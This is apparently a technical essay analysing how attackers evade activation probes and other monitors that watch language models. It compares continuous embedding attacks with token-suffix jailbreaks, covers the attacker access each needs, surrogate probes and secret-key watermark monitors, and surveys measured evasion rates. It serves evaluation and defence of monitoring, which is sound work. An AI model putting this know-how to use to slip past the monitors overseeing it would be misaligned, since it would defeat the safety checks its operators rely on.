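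Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% to 27% of statements. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe's reading, by contrast, moved by 24% when Tiwari and colleagues removed the probe-only features and by only 5% when they removed the shared ones. Much of what this probe read could therefore change without changing the model's answer. When they chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the difference in answers changed was smaller, at 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. They also edited activations directly, so the experiment doesn't show that an input could have the same effect.

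Image recognition offers a precedent. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors of manipulated images, including some that read hidden layers. They found that attackers who knew how a detector worked could evade all ten, mostly with little extra distortion. These attacks are closer to an embedding perturbation than to a suffix of real tokens, because pixel values can vary almost continuously.

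### Limits of the local argument

The angle formula assumes both functions are linear, which is accurate only for small shifts. Suppose curvature reduces the fall in the score by 0.15t² after a shift of length t. In the earlier example, the shift needed at 60° would rise from 1.15 to 1.30. At 10°, the score would never fall by more than about 0.2 in the chosen direction. With curvature of the opposite sign, the shift needed at 10° would drop from 5.76 to 2.67. A small angle therefore makes evasion with a small shift difficult, but a longer or less direct route may still work.

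The distance formula is similarly limited when the boundary is curved. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) shows that two inputs at the same distance from a curved boundary can have different chances of crossing it under natural variation. For networks made of linear pieces, *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proves that the linear distance is exact if the boundary is closer than the edge of the piece containing the input. Transformers are not made of linear pieces, so this check does not apply to them.

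An embedding perturbation must also stay within its radius ε. If the whole input table can move by at most 2, the perturbation can achieve the required shift at 60° but not at 10°, where it can lower the score by only about 0.69. A soft prompt has no such limit, but its vectors may end up far from where they started, and the gradients there can differ greatly from those at the start.

Evading several probes at once is harder than evading one. Suppose two probes have gradients of equal length in the same plane as g, one at 60° on each side of it. Evading either probe alone requires a shift of only 1.15. But their gradients add up to a vector along g, so any shift that lowers both scores also lowers compliance. A set of probes can block evasion to first order even if no single probe's gradient points along g. They do so if some weighted sum of their gradients, with nonnegative weights that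 are not all zero, points along g or equals zero.

This protection comes from separate thresholds. A probe that adds up contributions from every layer produces one score per token, so the extra layers change the direction of the vector a without adding another condition for the attacker to meet. Averaging over tokens likewise leaves one condition for the whole prompt. Taking the highest token score creates a condition for every token but increases false alarms, as Doda and Kramár and colleagues found.

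An attacker may be able to satisfy even a large number of conditions. Separate scores for 100 tokens at 32 layers would give 3,200 conditions, compared with 409,600 input coordinates. Adding conditions can lengthen the shortest successful shift but never shorten it, so extra conditions help the defender most when ε is small. A probe applied to the model's answer may have a further advantage, because the activations it scores depend partly on the harmful text the attacker wants.

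### Ordinary typos can move the score

Even unoptimized input changes can move a probe's score. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe to separate malicious prompts from benign ones, using 168,440 samples from 29 public datasets. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions meant to redirect a model from its task. The probe took its input from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the final token of the user's message. They trained it on clean text, then tested it on held-out prompts with an average of 3.3 character edits, such as neighbouring-key typos, changed punctuation and misplaced capitals.

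At a false positive rate of 1%, recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the share of malicious prompts that the probe missed rose from 2.6% to 14.6%. At a false positive rate of 5%, recall fell only from 99.5% to 96.7%.

David and colleagues reset the threshold for the edited text to keep the false positive rate fixed, so an operator who left the threshold unchanged would see different figures. Because benign scores rose slightly on average, an unchanged threshold would probably have flagged more benign prompts and missed fewer malicious ones than the reset threshold did. Some individual scores still moved far enough to cross a fixed threshold. The typical malicious prompt's score hardly changed, but about one in twenty fell by 0.49 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

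The models' answers changed less. In a separate test on three models, an AI judge rated 82% to 96% of answers as substantively the same after this level of editing, depending on the model and the type of prompt. David and colleagues did not combine this test with the probe's decisions, so their results do not give a joint success rate.

An edit's effect on the activation depends heavily on its position. A typo turned the activation at its own position by an average of 43° to 56°, but ten tokens later the effect was less than 15% as large. A single typo or missing space ten tokens before the probe's position turned the activation there by 3° to 5°. Changing the final punctuation mark turned it by 8° or 26°, depending on the replacement. For comparison, the activations of different prompts were 35° apart on average.

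These angles limit how much the score can change. An activation that turns by 5° without changing its length moves by about 0.09 times that length, and one that turns by 26° moves by about 0.45 times. A linear probe's score can change by at most ‖w‖ times the distance moved.

Reading more tokens helped more than using a more complex classifier. A small neural network reading a single position lost 12.5 points of recall, about as much as the linear probe reading the same position. Three probes that combined information from the whole message lost at most 0.5 points. But with a typo in every second word, the one that averages over tokens lost 16.8 points. The two that weight tokens unequally lost about 4, and the single-position linear probe lost 6.9.

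Training the linear probe on text with typos raised its recall on the edited prompts to 93.8%. Adding a fixed, neutral text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and training the probe to read the end of that text raised recall to 98.7%. David and colleagues did not test either method against inputs optimized to defeat it.

Changing the dataset reduced the linear probe's recall more than typos did. When the probe was tested on each dataset after training without it, recall on clean text averaged only 38.9% across the seven datasets that contained both malicious and benign prompts. Typos lowered that average by another 3.5 percentage points.

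## Why the restriction to real tokens makes evasion harder

An attacker who controls the input vectors can adjust them in small steps until the probe no longer flags the input but the model still gives the harmful answer. An attacker who can send only text has to find existing tokens whose embeddings produce the same result.

### A toy example

Suppose that embeddings have only two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and that the attacker adds one row to the prompt. The model gives the harmful output when

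x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≥ 1

and the probe stays quiet when

x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.2

The point (0.8, 0.6) meets both conditions, because the two expressions come to 1.1 and 0.2. An attacker who can add any vector therefore succeeds. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the attacker fails:

| Token | x₁ + 0.5x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Result | Distance from (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0) | 1.20 | 1.2 | Harmful output, probe flags | 0.72 |
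| (0.9, 0.3) | 1.05 | 0.6 | Harmful output, probe flags | 0.32 |
| (0.5, 0.6) | 0.80 | −0.1 | No harmful output, probe quiet | 0.30 |
| (0, 0.9) | 0.45 | −0.9 | No harmful output, probe quiet | 0.85 |

Rounding a successful free point to the nearest token does not work here. The nearest token, (0.5, 0.6), no longer produces the harmful output, and the next nearest, (0.9, 0.3), triggers the probe. Rounding fails because the free point lies exactly on the probe's boundary and about 0.09 from the boundary for harmful output, while the nearest token is 0.3 away. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports the same problem in real models, where rounding usually moved an optimized vector too far for it to keep its effect.

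Mixing the four tokens doesn't help either. Multiplying the first condition by four, subtracting the second and dividing by three shows that x₁ + x₂ must be at least 1.27. For each of the four tokens, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.2, so the same limit holds for any weighted average of them. If the model simply averaged the suffix's vectors, no suffix of any length would work. Real models combine tokens in more complicated ways, so a longer string can have effects that no average has.

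A fifth token at (0.6, 1.0) would give the attacker a solution, because the two expressions come to 1.1 and −0.4 there. But this token is 0.45 from the free point, so rounding would still select (0.5, 0.6) and fail.

### No solution, or a missed one

The attack fails with four tokens because no solution exists, and with five because rounding misses the one that does. An evaluator who sees only the failed attack cannot tell which happened. In the toy example, the evaluator can find out by trying all five tokens, but nobody can try all 10⁸² suffixes of 16 tokens.

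Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, avoided this problem by building test cases with known solutions. They inserted large numbers of short token strings into ordinary text and recorded which ones made GPT-2, a small early language model, produce a particular rare word fragment. They then ran two existing token searches to see whether either could find a string that produced the same output. The better search found a solution in only 11% of cases and the other in 3%. When the searches could use ten times as many tokens, these rates rose to 31% and 10%.

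The same two searches made Vicuna produce toxic words in at most 8% of attempts. Carlini and colleagues warned that such failures did not prove the model robust, and conjectured that a better search would succeed. Later in 2023, Zou and colleagues published their suffix search. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) gives its success rate on Vicuna-7B as 100%. The two tests used different targets and measures of success, so the rates are not directly comparable. Still, much of Vicuna's apparent robustness seems to have come from the earlier searches being weak.

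A defender can also deliberately make searches fail. *Snare* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model so that suffix searches settle on decoy strings that look promising but don't work. It reports an average success rate below 0.01% and says the defense holds up even when the attacker knows about the decoys. The defense is useful against the searches tested, but it works by diverting them to decoys, so its success is no reason to think that working suffixes have disappeared.

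Some theoretical results support the idea that restricting attacks to real tokens makes evasion harder. *MEMSAD* (2026), which proposes a detector for malicious entries in an AI agent's memory, proves that finding the best token-based evasion of such a detector is NP-hard, while the corresponding continuous problem is tractable as long as the same neurons in the network stay active. But the proof concerns the hardest cases and the best possible evasion, and an attacker may need only a fairly good one. The continuous problem is also harder in practice than this comparison suggests, because a search may have to cross many regions where different neurons are active.

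### Why single swaps mislead a search

The gradients that guide many token searches describe the effect of a tiny shift, whereas a swap moves a row all the way to another embedding, about 1.41 embedding lengths away if the two tokens are unrelated. Suppose that a shift of t embedding lengths toward the new token lowers the probe's score by

t − 0.8t²

The gradient at the starting point predicts that a shift of size t will lower the score by t. For a shift of 0.1, the score falls by 0.092, which is close to the prediction. For the full swap, the gradient predicts a fall of 1.41, but the score rises by 0.18. An attacker with a soft prompt can stop after 0.1, compute a new gradient and change direction, while an attacker limited to real tokens has to make the full swap.

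A token search has to run the model on many candidate swaps to find which ones help. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these trial runs account for most of the computation when the target is a large model.

The effect of a swap also depends on the other tokens, because attention combines information from different positions. Suppose the probe's score is 3 and the attacker needs it below 1. Replacing one token raises the score to 3.5, and replacing another raises it to 3.4, but replacing both lowers it to 0.8. A search that changes one token at a time and keeps only improvements would reject both swaps and miss the pair. Testing pairs directly takes much more compute, because with a vocabulary of 128,256, a 16-token suffix has about 2 million possible single swaps and about 2 trillion double swaps. A continuous search can get stuck too, but it can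 adjust all 16 embedding vectors slightly in a single step.

### Continuous relaxations of token search

Some searches use a continuous relaxation, which temporarily drops the requirement that every input embedding match a token. They represent each position as a weighted mix of all the embeddings in the vocabulary, use gradients to adjust the weights, and gradually push each mix toward a single token. At the end, the attacker keeps the token with the largest weight at each position.

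In the toy example with five tokens, a mix of 55% (0.9, 0.3) and 45% (0.6, 1.0) gives the point (0.765, 0.615), which meets both conditions. But the token with the larger weight, (0.9, 0.3), triggers the probe. Concentrating the weights gradually lets the search correct for this by shifting toward the other token, though it may not do so.

A relaxed search can also find a working mix when no single token works. If the fifth token were at (0.3, 1.2), it wouldn't produce the harmful output, so every token would fail. But an even mix of that token and the one at (1.2, 0) would be at (0.75, 0.6), which meets both conditions. The attacker therefore has to test the final tokens to learn whether the attack works.

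Results with such methods vary widely. Cakar and colleagues found that a relaxed search on Llama-2-7b-chat did at least as well as a standard token search and ran about 33 times as fast. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) applied a relaxation to models that score the steps of a mathematical solution. With added tokens, one model's average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95, but Skywork-7B's rose only from 0.29 to 0.35, and Qwen-7B's fell from 0.66 to 0.44. The paper says Qwen-7B resists the optimization entirely. But a search for high scores that ends below its starting point has plainly gone wrong, and its failure doesn't rule out a string that would raise the score.

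### When text splits into different tokens

An attacker may find a token sequence that works but be unable to submit it, because most services accept text, which the operator's tokenizer then splits into tokens. The same text can often be split in several ways, but a standard tokenizer always returns the same split, called the canonical one. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) argues that relying on this one split leaves models vulnerable to unusual splits of the same text. To exploit that weakness, an attacker would have to feed tokens directly to the model, which is not possible for someone who can send only text.

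*Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (Yan and Murawaki, 2025) gives the example of a model that generates "no" and "body" as separate tokens. Together they spell "nobody", which the tokenizer encodes as one token when it processes the text again. The model then receives one different embedding in place of the original two, so its activations from that point on may also change.

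To see how often this happens, Yan and Murawaki generated ordinary text with three models, decoded it and tokenized it again. With Llama-2-7b, only about 0.2% of tokens were inconsistent, but the new tokenization differed from the original in 3.9% of 25-token texts, 17.7% of 100-token texts and 53% of 400-token texts. The rates may be higher for optimized suffixes, which often contain token combinations that a tokenizer would rarely produce from normal writing.

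Attack software usually checks whether a suffix's tokens can be produced from real text by converting them to text and tokenizing it again. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, notes that checking the suffix alone misses tokens that merge where the suffix meets the request or the chat template. In 3,000 runs of a standard suffix search, with an average of 250 candidate prompts each, checking the whole conversation ruled out another 2% of sequences. The problem affected 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older checks could not be produced from any text.

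Correcting this and other tokenization errors raised measured attack success by up to 28% on some models. Tokenization errors can thus make an attack look more successful than it is, by counting strings that nobody could send, or less successful, by missing strings that would have worked.

### How a fluency constraint narrows the choice

A fluency constraint can rule out the only attacks that work. In the toy example, a rule that excludes the token at (0.6, 1.0) leaves the attacker with the original four tokens, none of which works.

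For example, suppose that one in 10⁴⁰ of all 16-token suffixes evades the probe and elicits the harmful output. About 10⁴² of the 10⁸² possible suffixes would then work. As calculated earlier, a perplexity limit of 100 leaves at most 10³² suffixes. If these were no more likely to work than the others, the expected number that work would be at most 10⁻⁸, so there would almost certainly be none.

The constraint also makes the remaining solutions harder to reach by changing one token at a time. Suppose a 16-token suffix has a perplexity of 50, and a swap puts in a token a million times less likely than the old one. The swap also makes the next token a thousand times less likely, because it no longer fits the token before it. The perplexity rises by a factor of 10^(9/16), or about 3.7, to roughly 183. A search that limits perplexity to 100 would reject the swap, even if changing the next token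 as well would have restored fluency.

Fluent text may, however, be much more likely to work than a random string of tokens. Language models are trained on ordinary writing, and a persuasive paragraph can affect them in ways that few random strings would. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a standard suffix search with an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request in response to each refusal. On Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the rewriting attack succeeded on 97% of requests within ten steps, compared with 73% for the suffix search. This doesn't contradict the rule that a constraint can never improve the best available suffix, because the rewrites could change the whole request. The test included no probe, and a probe might easily detect a fluent request that states its purpose plainly.

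### Larger models and limited search budgets

In July 2026, Cakar and colleagues reported that larger models resisted suffix attacks better than smaller ones. They applied their relaxed search to four of Google's open Gemma 3 models:

| Model size | Measured attack success |
|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 100% |
| 1 billion | 58% |
| 4 billion | 34% |
| 12 billion | 0% |

The 27-billion-parameter model was not tested because the attack had already failed on the 12-billion one. The smallest model's answers became incoherent, so its 100% result is weak evidence about harmful output.

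The measure of success was also crude, because it counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. In a separate test on Llama-2-7b-chat, it gave a 39% success rate on harmful requests with no suffix, although two automated judges classified none of the answers as harmful. The rates for the smaller Gemma models may therefore be too high. Overcounting cannot explain the 0% rate for the 12-billion-parameter model, but the measure could have missed answers that began with an apology and then complied.

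Cakar and colleagues did not run longer searches with longer suffixes on larger models, partly because they lacked compute and partly because of safety concerns. The zero result on the 12-billion-parameter model could mean that no suffix of the tested length works on it, or that the search stopped too soon. They suggest that larger models may represent refusal in a more distributed way, but the experiment doesn't test whether this or too little search time explains the result. It also cannot separate the effect of size from differences in safety training.

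Other studies suggest that the attacker's compute budget matters a great deal. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2025) found that attack success rose smoothly with compute, and that models without explicit safety training did not become consistently more robust as they grew. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) found that success tends to rise with compute and then level off. A longer search on the 12-billion-parameter model might therefore succeed, or its success rate might level off close to zero.

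Ehghaghi and colleagues found that a suffix search needed about 20 times as much computation to reach 50% success on Qwen2.5-7B as on the 0.5-billion-parameter version. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each search step takes roughly 15 times as much computation. Most of the increase thus seems to come from running a bigger model, and the number of steps needed may have increased by only about a third. Ready-made jailbreak templates, which require no search, needed only 2.8 times as much computation on the larger model and still succeeded on 94% of requests.

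To save compute, an attacker may also optimize suffixes on a small model and apply them to a larger one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues transferred suffixes from the 0.5-billion-parameter model to Qwen3-8B, the suffixes succeeded on 15% of requests. More search on the small model did not raise this rate much further.

Training can affect an attack's success as much as model size does. The same suffix search succeeded on 36% of requests to Qwen3-4B and on 67% of requests to a version of the same size with additional safety training. That training used adversarial prompts in natural language, which may explain why it did not protect against optimized strings. It did reduce the rewriting attack's success rate from 98% to 75%.

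Resistance to a weak token search may be a poor predictor of resistance to a stronger one. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) trained models of several sizes to withstand random strings of tokens. None kept attack success below the 10% target under a stronger search guided by gradients. The models were trained for simple classification tasks such as spotting spam, so the exact threshold does not apply directly to chat models.

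### What a failed attack says about robustness

A simple calculation shows why the reliability of the search matters. Let p be the probability, before the test, that a successful input exists, and let r be the probability that the search finds one if it does. After a failed attack, the probability that a successful input exists is

p(1 − r)/(1 − pr)

Suppose p is 50%. If the search finds existing solutions 11% of the time, as the better search did in the GPT-2 tests, a failed attack lowers the probability that a solution exists from 50% to 47%. If the search finds them 95% of the time, a failed attack lowers it to about 5%. Newer token searches are probably more reliable than those of 2023, but nobody can measure r for a large model by checking every suffix.

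Continuous searches are likely to have a higher r, since they can take small steps and change all positions together. Carlini and colleagues found direct evidence for this in models that accept both images and text. An image enters such a model as a set of vectors that need not match any token, much like a soft prompt. Optimized images made all four models they tested produce toxic text on every attempt. At least one of these models was built on Vicuna, and their token searches against Vicuna had almost always failed.

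Continuous searches are also faster, so an evaluator can repeat them from different starting points. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, ran six text-based attacks on 33 open models, trying 727 prompts for each harmful request. This took an average of 1,731 seconds per request, compared with about 5 seconds for an attack on the embeddings. The embedding attack predicted the combined success rate of the six text-based attacks fairly well, with a correlation of 0.87 across models. But sending the plain request ranked the models even more accurately, so part of this agreement may reflect how readily each model refuses.

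A soft-prompt attack searches a larger set of inputs than a token attack, including every token suffix of the same length. A token attack is also more likely to miss a solution that exists. For both reasons, a failed token attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a failed soft-prompt attack.

Embedding perturbations with a small radius do not have this wider coverage. A failed soft-prompt search also does not prove that no soft prompt works, since the search may have stopped in a poor region. A suffix that still works after retokenization shows that text can evade that probe on that model, whereas a working soft prompt leaves open whether any text could.

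## What access each kind of attack requires

An attacker must find an input that evades the probe, then submit it to the model. The two steps need different access because the attacker can search on their own copy of a model but must submit the finished input through someone else's service.

### Four permissions

Four permissions matter: submitting vectors instead of text, computing the model's gradients, seeing the probe's weights or scores, and seeing only the probe's verdict.

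| | Submit vectors | Compute model gradients | See probe weights or scores | See only the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding perturbation | Required | Helps greatly | Helps greatly | Helps a little |
| Soft prompt | Required | Helps greatly | Helps greatly | Helps a little |
| Hard-token suffix | Not needed | Helps | Helps greatly | Helps a little |
| Suffix with a fluency constraint | Not needed | Helps | Helps greatly | Helps a little |

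Attacks that use perturbed embeddings or soft prompts require a service that accepts vectors as input, because no text produces those vectors. Other kinds of access, such as to gradients, only make it easier to search for an attack. Gradients help less when the attack searches over tokens, because they poorly predict the effect of replacing one token with another.

With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and gradients of both the model and the probe. With score-only access, the attacker sees only the probe's score for each input, and with decision-only access, only whether the service blocked or allowed it. After a block, the attacker may not know whether the probe stopped the answer or the model refused. An operator can also record a flag without telling the user, which hides the probe's decision but still lets the harmful answer reach the user.

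Access to the model and access to the probe are separate. For a linear probe that reads one activation, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is

a = Jᵀw

Here w denotes the probe's weights, and J is a table of how fast each number in the activation changes with each input coordinate. Computing J requires the model's weights. An attacker needs w to know which way to move the activation to lower the score, and the model's weights to know which input changes would move it that way.

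An attacker who sees scores but has no gradients can estimate a gradient by changing one coordinate at a time. For a soft prompt with 65,536 coordinates, that takes about 65,536 queries, and the estimate holds only near the starting point. An attacker who sees only verdicts learns even less. If an input scores 3 and the threshold is 1, the attacker can't tell that a change lowering the score to 2.8 is progress, because the verdict stays the same.

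*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured how an attacker's access affects a different kind of monitor, a second model that rates its confidence in a first model's answers about images. The paper reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level. Average AUROC over twelve pairs of models was 0.655 without an attack, 0.480 when the attacker saw scores, and 0.287 with white-box access. The white-box attack changed the ratings but left the first model's answers identical.

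Score-only access can be nearly as useful as white-box access when the detector is simple. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, tested a small detector that reads token embeddings directly. Token substitutions evaded it 93.3% of the time with score-only access and every time with white-box access. A small embedding perturbation never evaded it, lowering the average score only from 3.681 to 3.675, with the threshold at zero. The token search accepted any substitution that lowered the score, so some altered prompts may no longer have made the original request, and these rates measure evasion of the detector rather than joint success.

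### Why text-only services exclude continuous inputs

A service that accepts only text looks up the embeddings itself, so the model receives only vectors from its embedding table. Someone who has found a working soft prompt on a private copy of the model therefore cannot submit it to the service.

Some software for running language models accepts vectors as input. vLLM, an open-source example, accepts them only if the operator turns the feature on. Its documentation warns that vectors of the wrong shape may crash the program and tells operators to enable the feature only for trusted users. Although the warning is about crashes, the advice also suits the risk that users will evade safeguards. The interface lets users place vectors before or after ordinary text, which is the form a soft prompt takes.

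Operators have legitimate reasons to enable the feature. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* mentions systems that have already produced embeddings, such as an image encoder or a document retrieval pipeline. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* presents the feature as a privacy measure, because users can convert sensitive text to vectors before it reaches the server. In one arrangement NVIDIA describes, an intermediary program converts the text and forwards the vectors. People who can reach only that program still send text, so they cannot submit a soft prompt, but whoever controls the program can.

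Users who are allowed to submit vectors often have some access to the model. NVIDIA requires the embeddings to come from the same model the server runs, so the user needs that model's embedding table or a service that applies it. If the model has open weights, the user can download all of them and compute gradients.

Accepting vectors as input also weakens other safeguards. As NVIDIA explains, submitted vectors skip the tokenizer and the embedding layer. A guard model can then screen the answers but not the prompts. The probe still works because the model computes activations for any input, so the operator depends more on the probe.

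An operator could reject any submitted vector that does not match a row in the embedding table, allowing for rounding. This would limit attackers to real tokens again. However, it would also reject most output from image encoders, which need not match any token. The check would weaken the privacy argument too, because a server that can match vectors to tokens can recover the text.

A service that accepts images takes nearly continuous input without any special setting. Pixel values are whole numbers, usually from 0 to 255, but a large image has enough of them for an attacker to make fine adjustments. The white-box attack on confidence ratings changed each value by at most 8 on that scale. An image gives an attacker less freedom than a soft prompt because its encoder can produce only some of the possible vectors. Images are still the most likely route for a continuous attack on a public service,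 since few public users would have permission to submit vectors.

### Removing the probe

Someone who runs an open-weights model on their own computers can leave the probe out, so they have no reason to search for a soft prompt that evades it. Kramár and colleagues describe monitors as additional systems that operate when a model is deployed, and Thapliyal describes the detector as attached to the model rather than built into it. The model generates text in the same way without either of them.

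A user who controls the software running an open model doesn't have to run a probe, but may still want a soft prompt to overcome the model's refusals. Schwinn and colleagues showed that this was possible with open models. The attack threatens safety training, and no probe can prevent it once the user controls the software. The user could also fine-tune the model to comply. The same applies to stolen weights, since the thief doesn't have to run the owner's monitors.

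Evading a probe matters only when someone else runs it. Many hosted services offer open-weights models, which users can download to compute gradients. If a service accepts only text, these users can still run white-box searches on the model, but they can submit only suffixes or other text. They can also submit soft prompts if the service accepts vectors.

Continuous attacks on probes are mainly a worst-case test. They give the attacker more freedom than most users have, so they are useful for finding weaknesses before deployment. A successful soft prompt is a reason to improve the probe even if no text produces the same result. It becomes a practical threat only if the service accepts vectors or another nearly continuous input, such as images. An operator deciding how urgently to fix the weakness should first check which inputs the service accepts.

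### Surrogate probes

An attacker who has the model but not the probe can train a surrogate, a substitute probe meant to resemble the real one. A surrogate is useful only to the extent that its decisions match those of the deployed probe. For two linear probes that read the same activation, the match depends on the angle φ between their weight vectors. If an attacker moves the activation a distance t straight against the surrogate's weights, the real score falls by

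t‖w‖ cos φ

where w is the real probe's weights. An angle of 20° preserves 94% of the fall that the attacker would get by knowing w, and an angle of 60° preserves half. If the two directions were unrelated in 4,096 dimensions, the effect would typically be about one sixty-fourth as large, and the score would be as likely to rise as to fall.

Probes trained for the same purpose on similar data may learn similar directions, since they all rely on signals already in the model. If so, keeping a probe's weights secret may give little protection. Randomly changing the training data or the starting weights might not help much either, if the resulting probes still rely on the same signal.

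### A monitor with a secret key

In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by adding a new signal to the model. Their key is a secret seed that generates a random direction in activation space. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to move its activations toward this direction during harmful answers and away from it during benign ones, with a second training term to keep its output close to the original model's. To monitor an answer, the operator measures how closely its activations align with the secret direction and takes a weighted average across tokens, with later tokens counting more.

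The attacker in this study knows the original model, the monitoring method and how the operator generates keys, but not the key. The attacker can send unlimited prompts to the service but never sees the monitor's scores or verdicts. The attacker can therefore fine-tune a copy of the model with a different key and look for prompts that evade the copy's monitor.

Aremu and colleagues compared the keyed monitor with an ordinary activation probe trained on the same data and layers, and with two guard models. They used AutoDAN, a published attack that searches for readable text to place before a request, and ran it once without any monitor and once with feedback from a surrogate. The surrogate for the ordinary probe was another probe trained independently. The surrogate for both guard models was a smaller guard model from the same family as one of them.

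The success measure was the share of harmful answers that the monitor missed, with its threshold set to flag 1% of benign cases. This equals one minus recall at a 1% false positive rate. A rate of 0.93 means the monitor missed 93 of every 100 harmful answers. Attempts that produced no harmful answer don't count, so the share of all attempts that succeeded may be lower.

| Monitor | Attack without a surrogate | Attack with a surrogate |
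|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activation probe | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Keyed monitor | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| LlamaGuard, a guard model | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| QwenGuard, a guard model | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The rise from 0.75 to 0.93 suggests the surrogate probe learned much the same boundary as the deployed one. The keyed monitor uses a direction the operator chose at random, so training another monitor doesn't reveal it. Aremu and colleagues say the rate fell to 0.37 because evading one random key doesn't carry over to another.

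This explains why the surrogate did not help, but not why the rate fell so much. A surrogate with no useful information should leave the rate near 0.68. The two searches produced different sets of harmful answers, and the second set may have been easier to detect for reasons unrelated to the key. The guard models have no key, yet their rates also fell when the attacker used a surrogate.

An attacker can also ignore the surrogate, so the fairer comparison uses the more successful of the two attacks against each monitor. The ordinary probe then misses 93% of harmful answers and the keyed monitor misses 68%, which is still an improvement but a much smaller one than from 93% to 37%. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the key, because the keyed monitor involved fine-tuning the model and the ordinary probe did not.

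The best evidence that the key itself matters comes from testing the same prompts against several keys. Aremu and colleagues selected prompts that evaded a monitor with one key, so the evasion rate for that key was 100% by construction. Against monitors with other keys, the rate averaged 37%, with a range of 24% to 59% and a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. An attacker who obtained the real key would therefore have a large advantage.

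Aremu and colleagues also tested whether attacking several keys at once would help. Of 1,000 candidate prompts, 16 produced harmful answers that evaded four different keys, and six of those 16 (37.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 61%) also evaded a fifth. This is almost the same as the rate after evading one key. Aremu and colleagues suggest that the remaining evasions come from answers that produce a weak signal under any key. If that were the main explanation, prompts that evaded four keys should evade a fifth more often than prompts that evaded only one. The results show no such increase, but the sample is too small to rule it out.

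The protection also depends on hiding the monitor's verdicts from the attacker. If each harmful answer independently had a 37% chance of evading the monitor, an attacker who could see the verdicts would need about 2.7 harmful answers on average to find one that evaded it. Five would give a 90% chance of finding at least one. Aremu and colleagues count the attack as failed if the monitor flags the first harmful answer. This rule suits a service that investigates or closes an account after one flag, but not one that lets the same person keep trying. They make no claim about attackers who can query the deployed monitor.

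In another test, Aremu and colleagues prepared the attacks on a different model, Mistral-7B, and sent them unchanged to the monitored Qwen model. AutoDAN prompts drew harmful answers from the original Qwen model on 31.7% of attempts, but only 0.5% of attempts on the monitored model drew a harmful answer without being detected. For requests translated into other languages, these rates were 24.2% and 13.2%. The monitor was therefore much less effective against translation, which needs no gradients or special access.

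The fine-tuning slightly reduced ability. Average scores on seven standard tests changed by between +0.1 and −2.2 percentage points, with the largest loss in programming. Like any other monitor, this one protects only a model that the operator controls, because someone with the fine-tuned weights could run the model without checking its activations.

### Attackers who see only the model's behaviour

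Some tests that researchers describe as adaptive give the attacker no information about the monitor. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested five methods for detecting prompt injections from a model's internal computation. They assembled 2,000 attacks for each of two open models, replacing some failed attacks with altered versions that succeeded. They altered these attacks using only the model's behaviour, without detector scores. The altered versions made up 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen3.6 and 234 of the 569 on Gemma 4.

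Successful attacks were harder than failed ones for some methods to detect and easier for others. PIShield, a probe trained to recognize injected instructions, separated failed attacks on Qwen from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.898, but its AUROC for successful attacks was 0.637. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction, had an AUROC of 0.691 for failed attacks and 0.949 for successful ones. Both methods showed the same pattern on Gemma.

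An attacker who improves a prompt using only the model's responses may therefore evade one monitor by accident and be easier for another to detect. Gupta and Tembey caution that differences in wording, length or attack type may explain part of the pattern. They leave to future work tests of either monitor against an attacker who can see its scores.

Kramár and colleagues also use the term "adaptive red teaming" for a test in which the attacker gets no feedback from the probe. In the final version, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request as a story in a single attempt. An earlier version gave the attacking model feedback on its success over several rounds, but it was not significantly more effective. The selected probe's miss rate on these stories therefore measures how often it misses disguised text, not how often it would miss attacks optimized against it.

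Attackers who can only submit text can also learn from a probe's decisions. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, Blandfort and Graham (2025) gave language models feedback on their earlier attempts, and the models were able to write ordinary text that a probe for detecting high-stakes conversations misclassified.

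## Measured success with continuous inputs and with real tokens

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) reports that continuous inputs cut the recall of probes trained to detect harmfulness from 100% to 0% while still jailbreaking the model 90% of the time. If both figures come from the same inputs, about 90% of attempts both jailbroke the model and evaded the probe.

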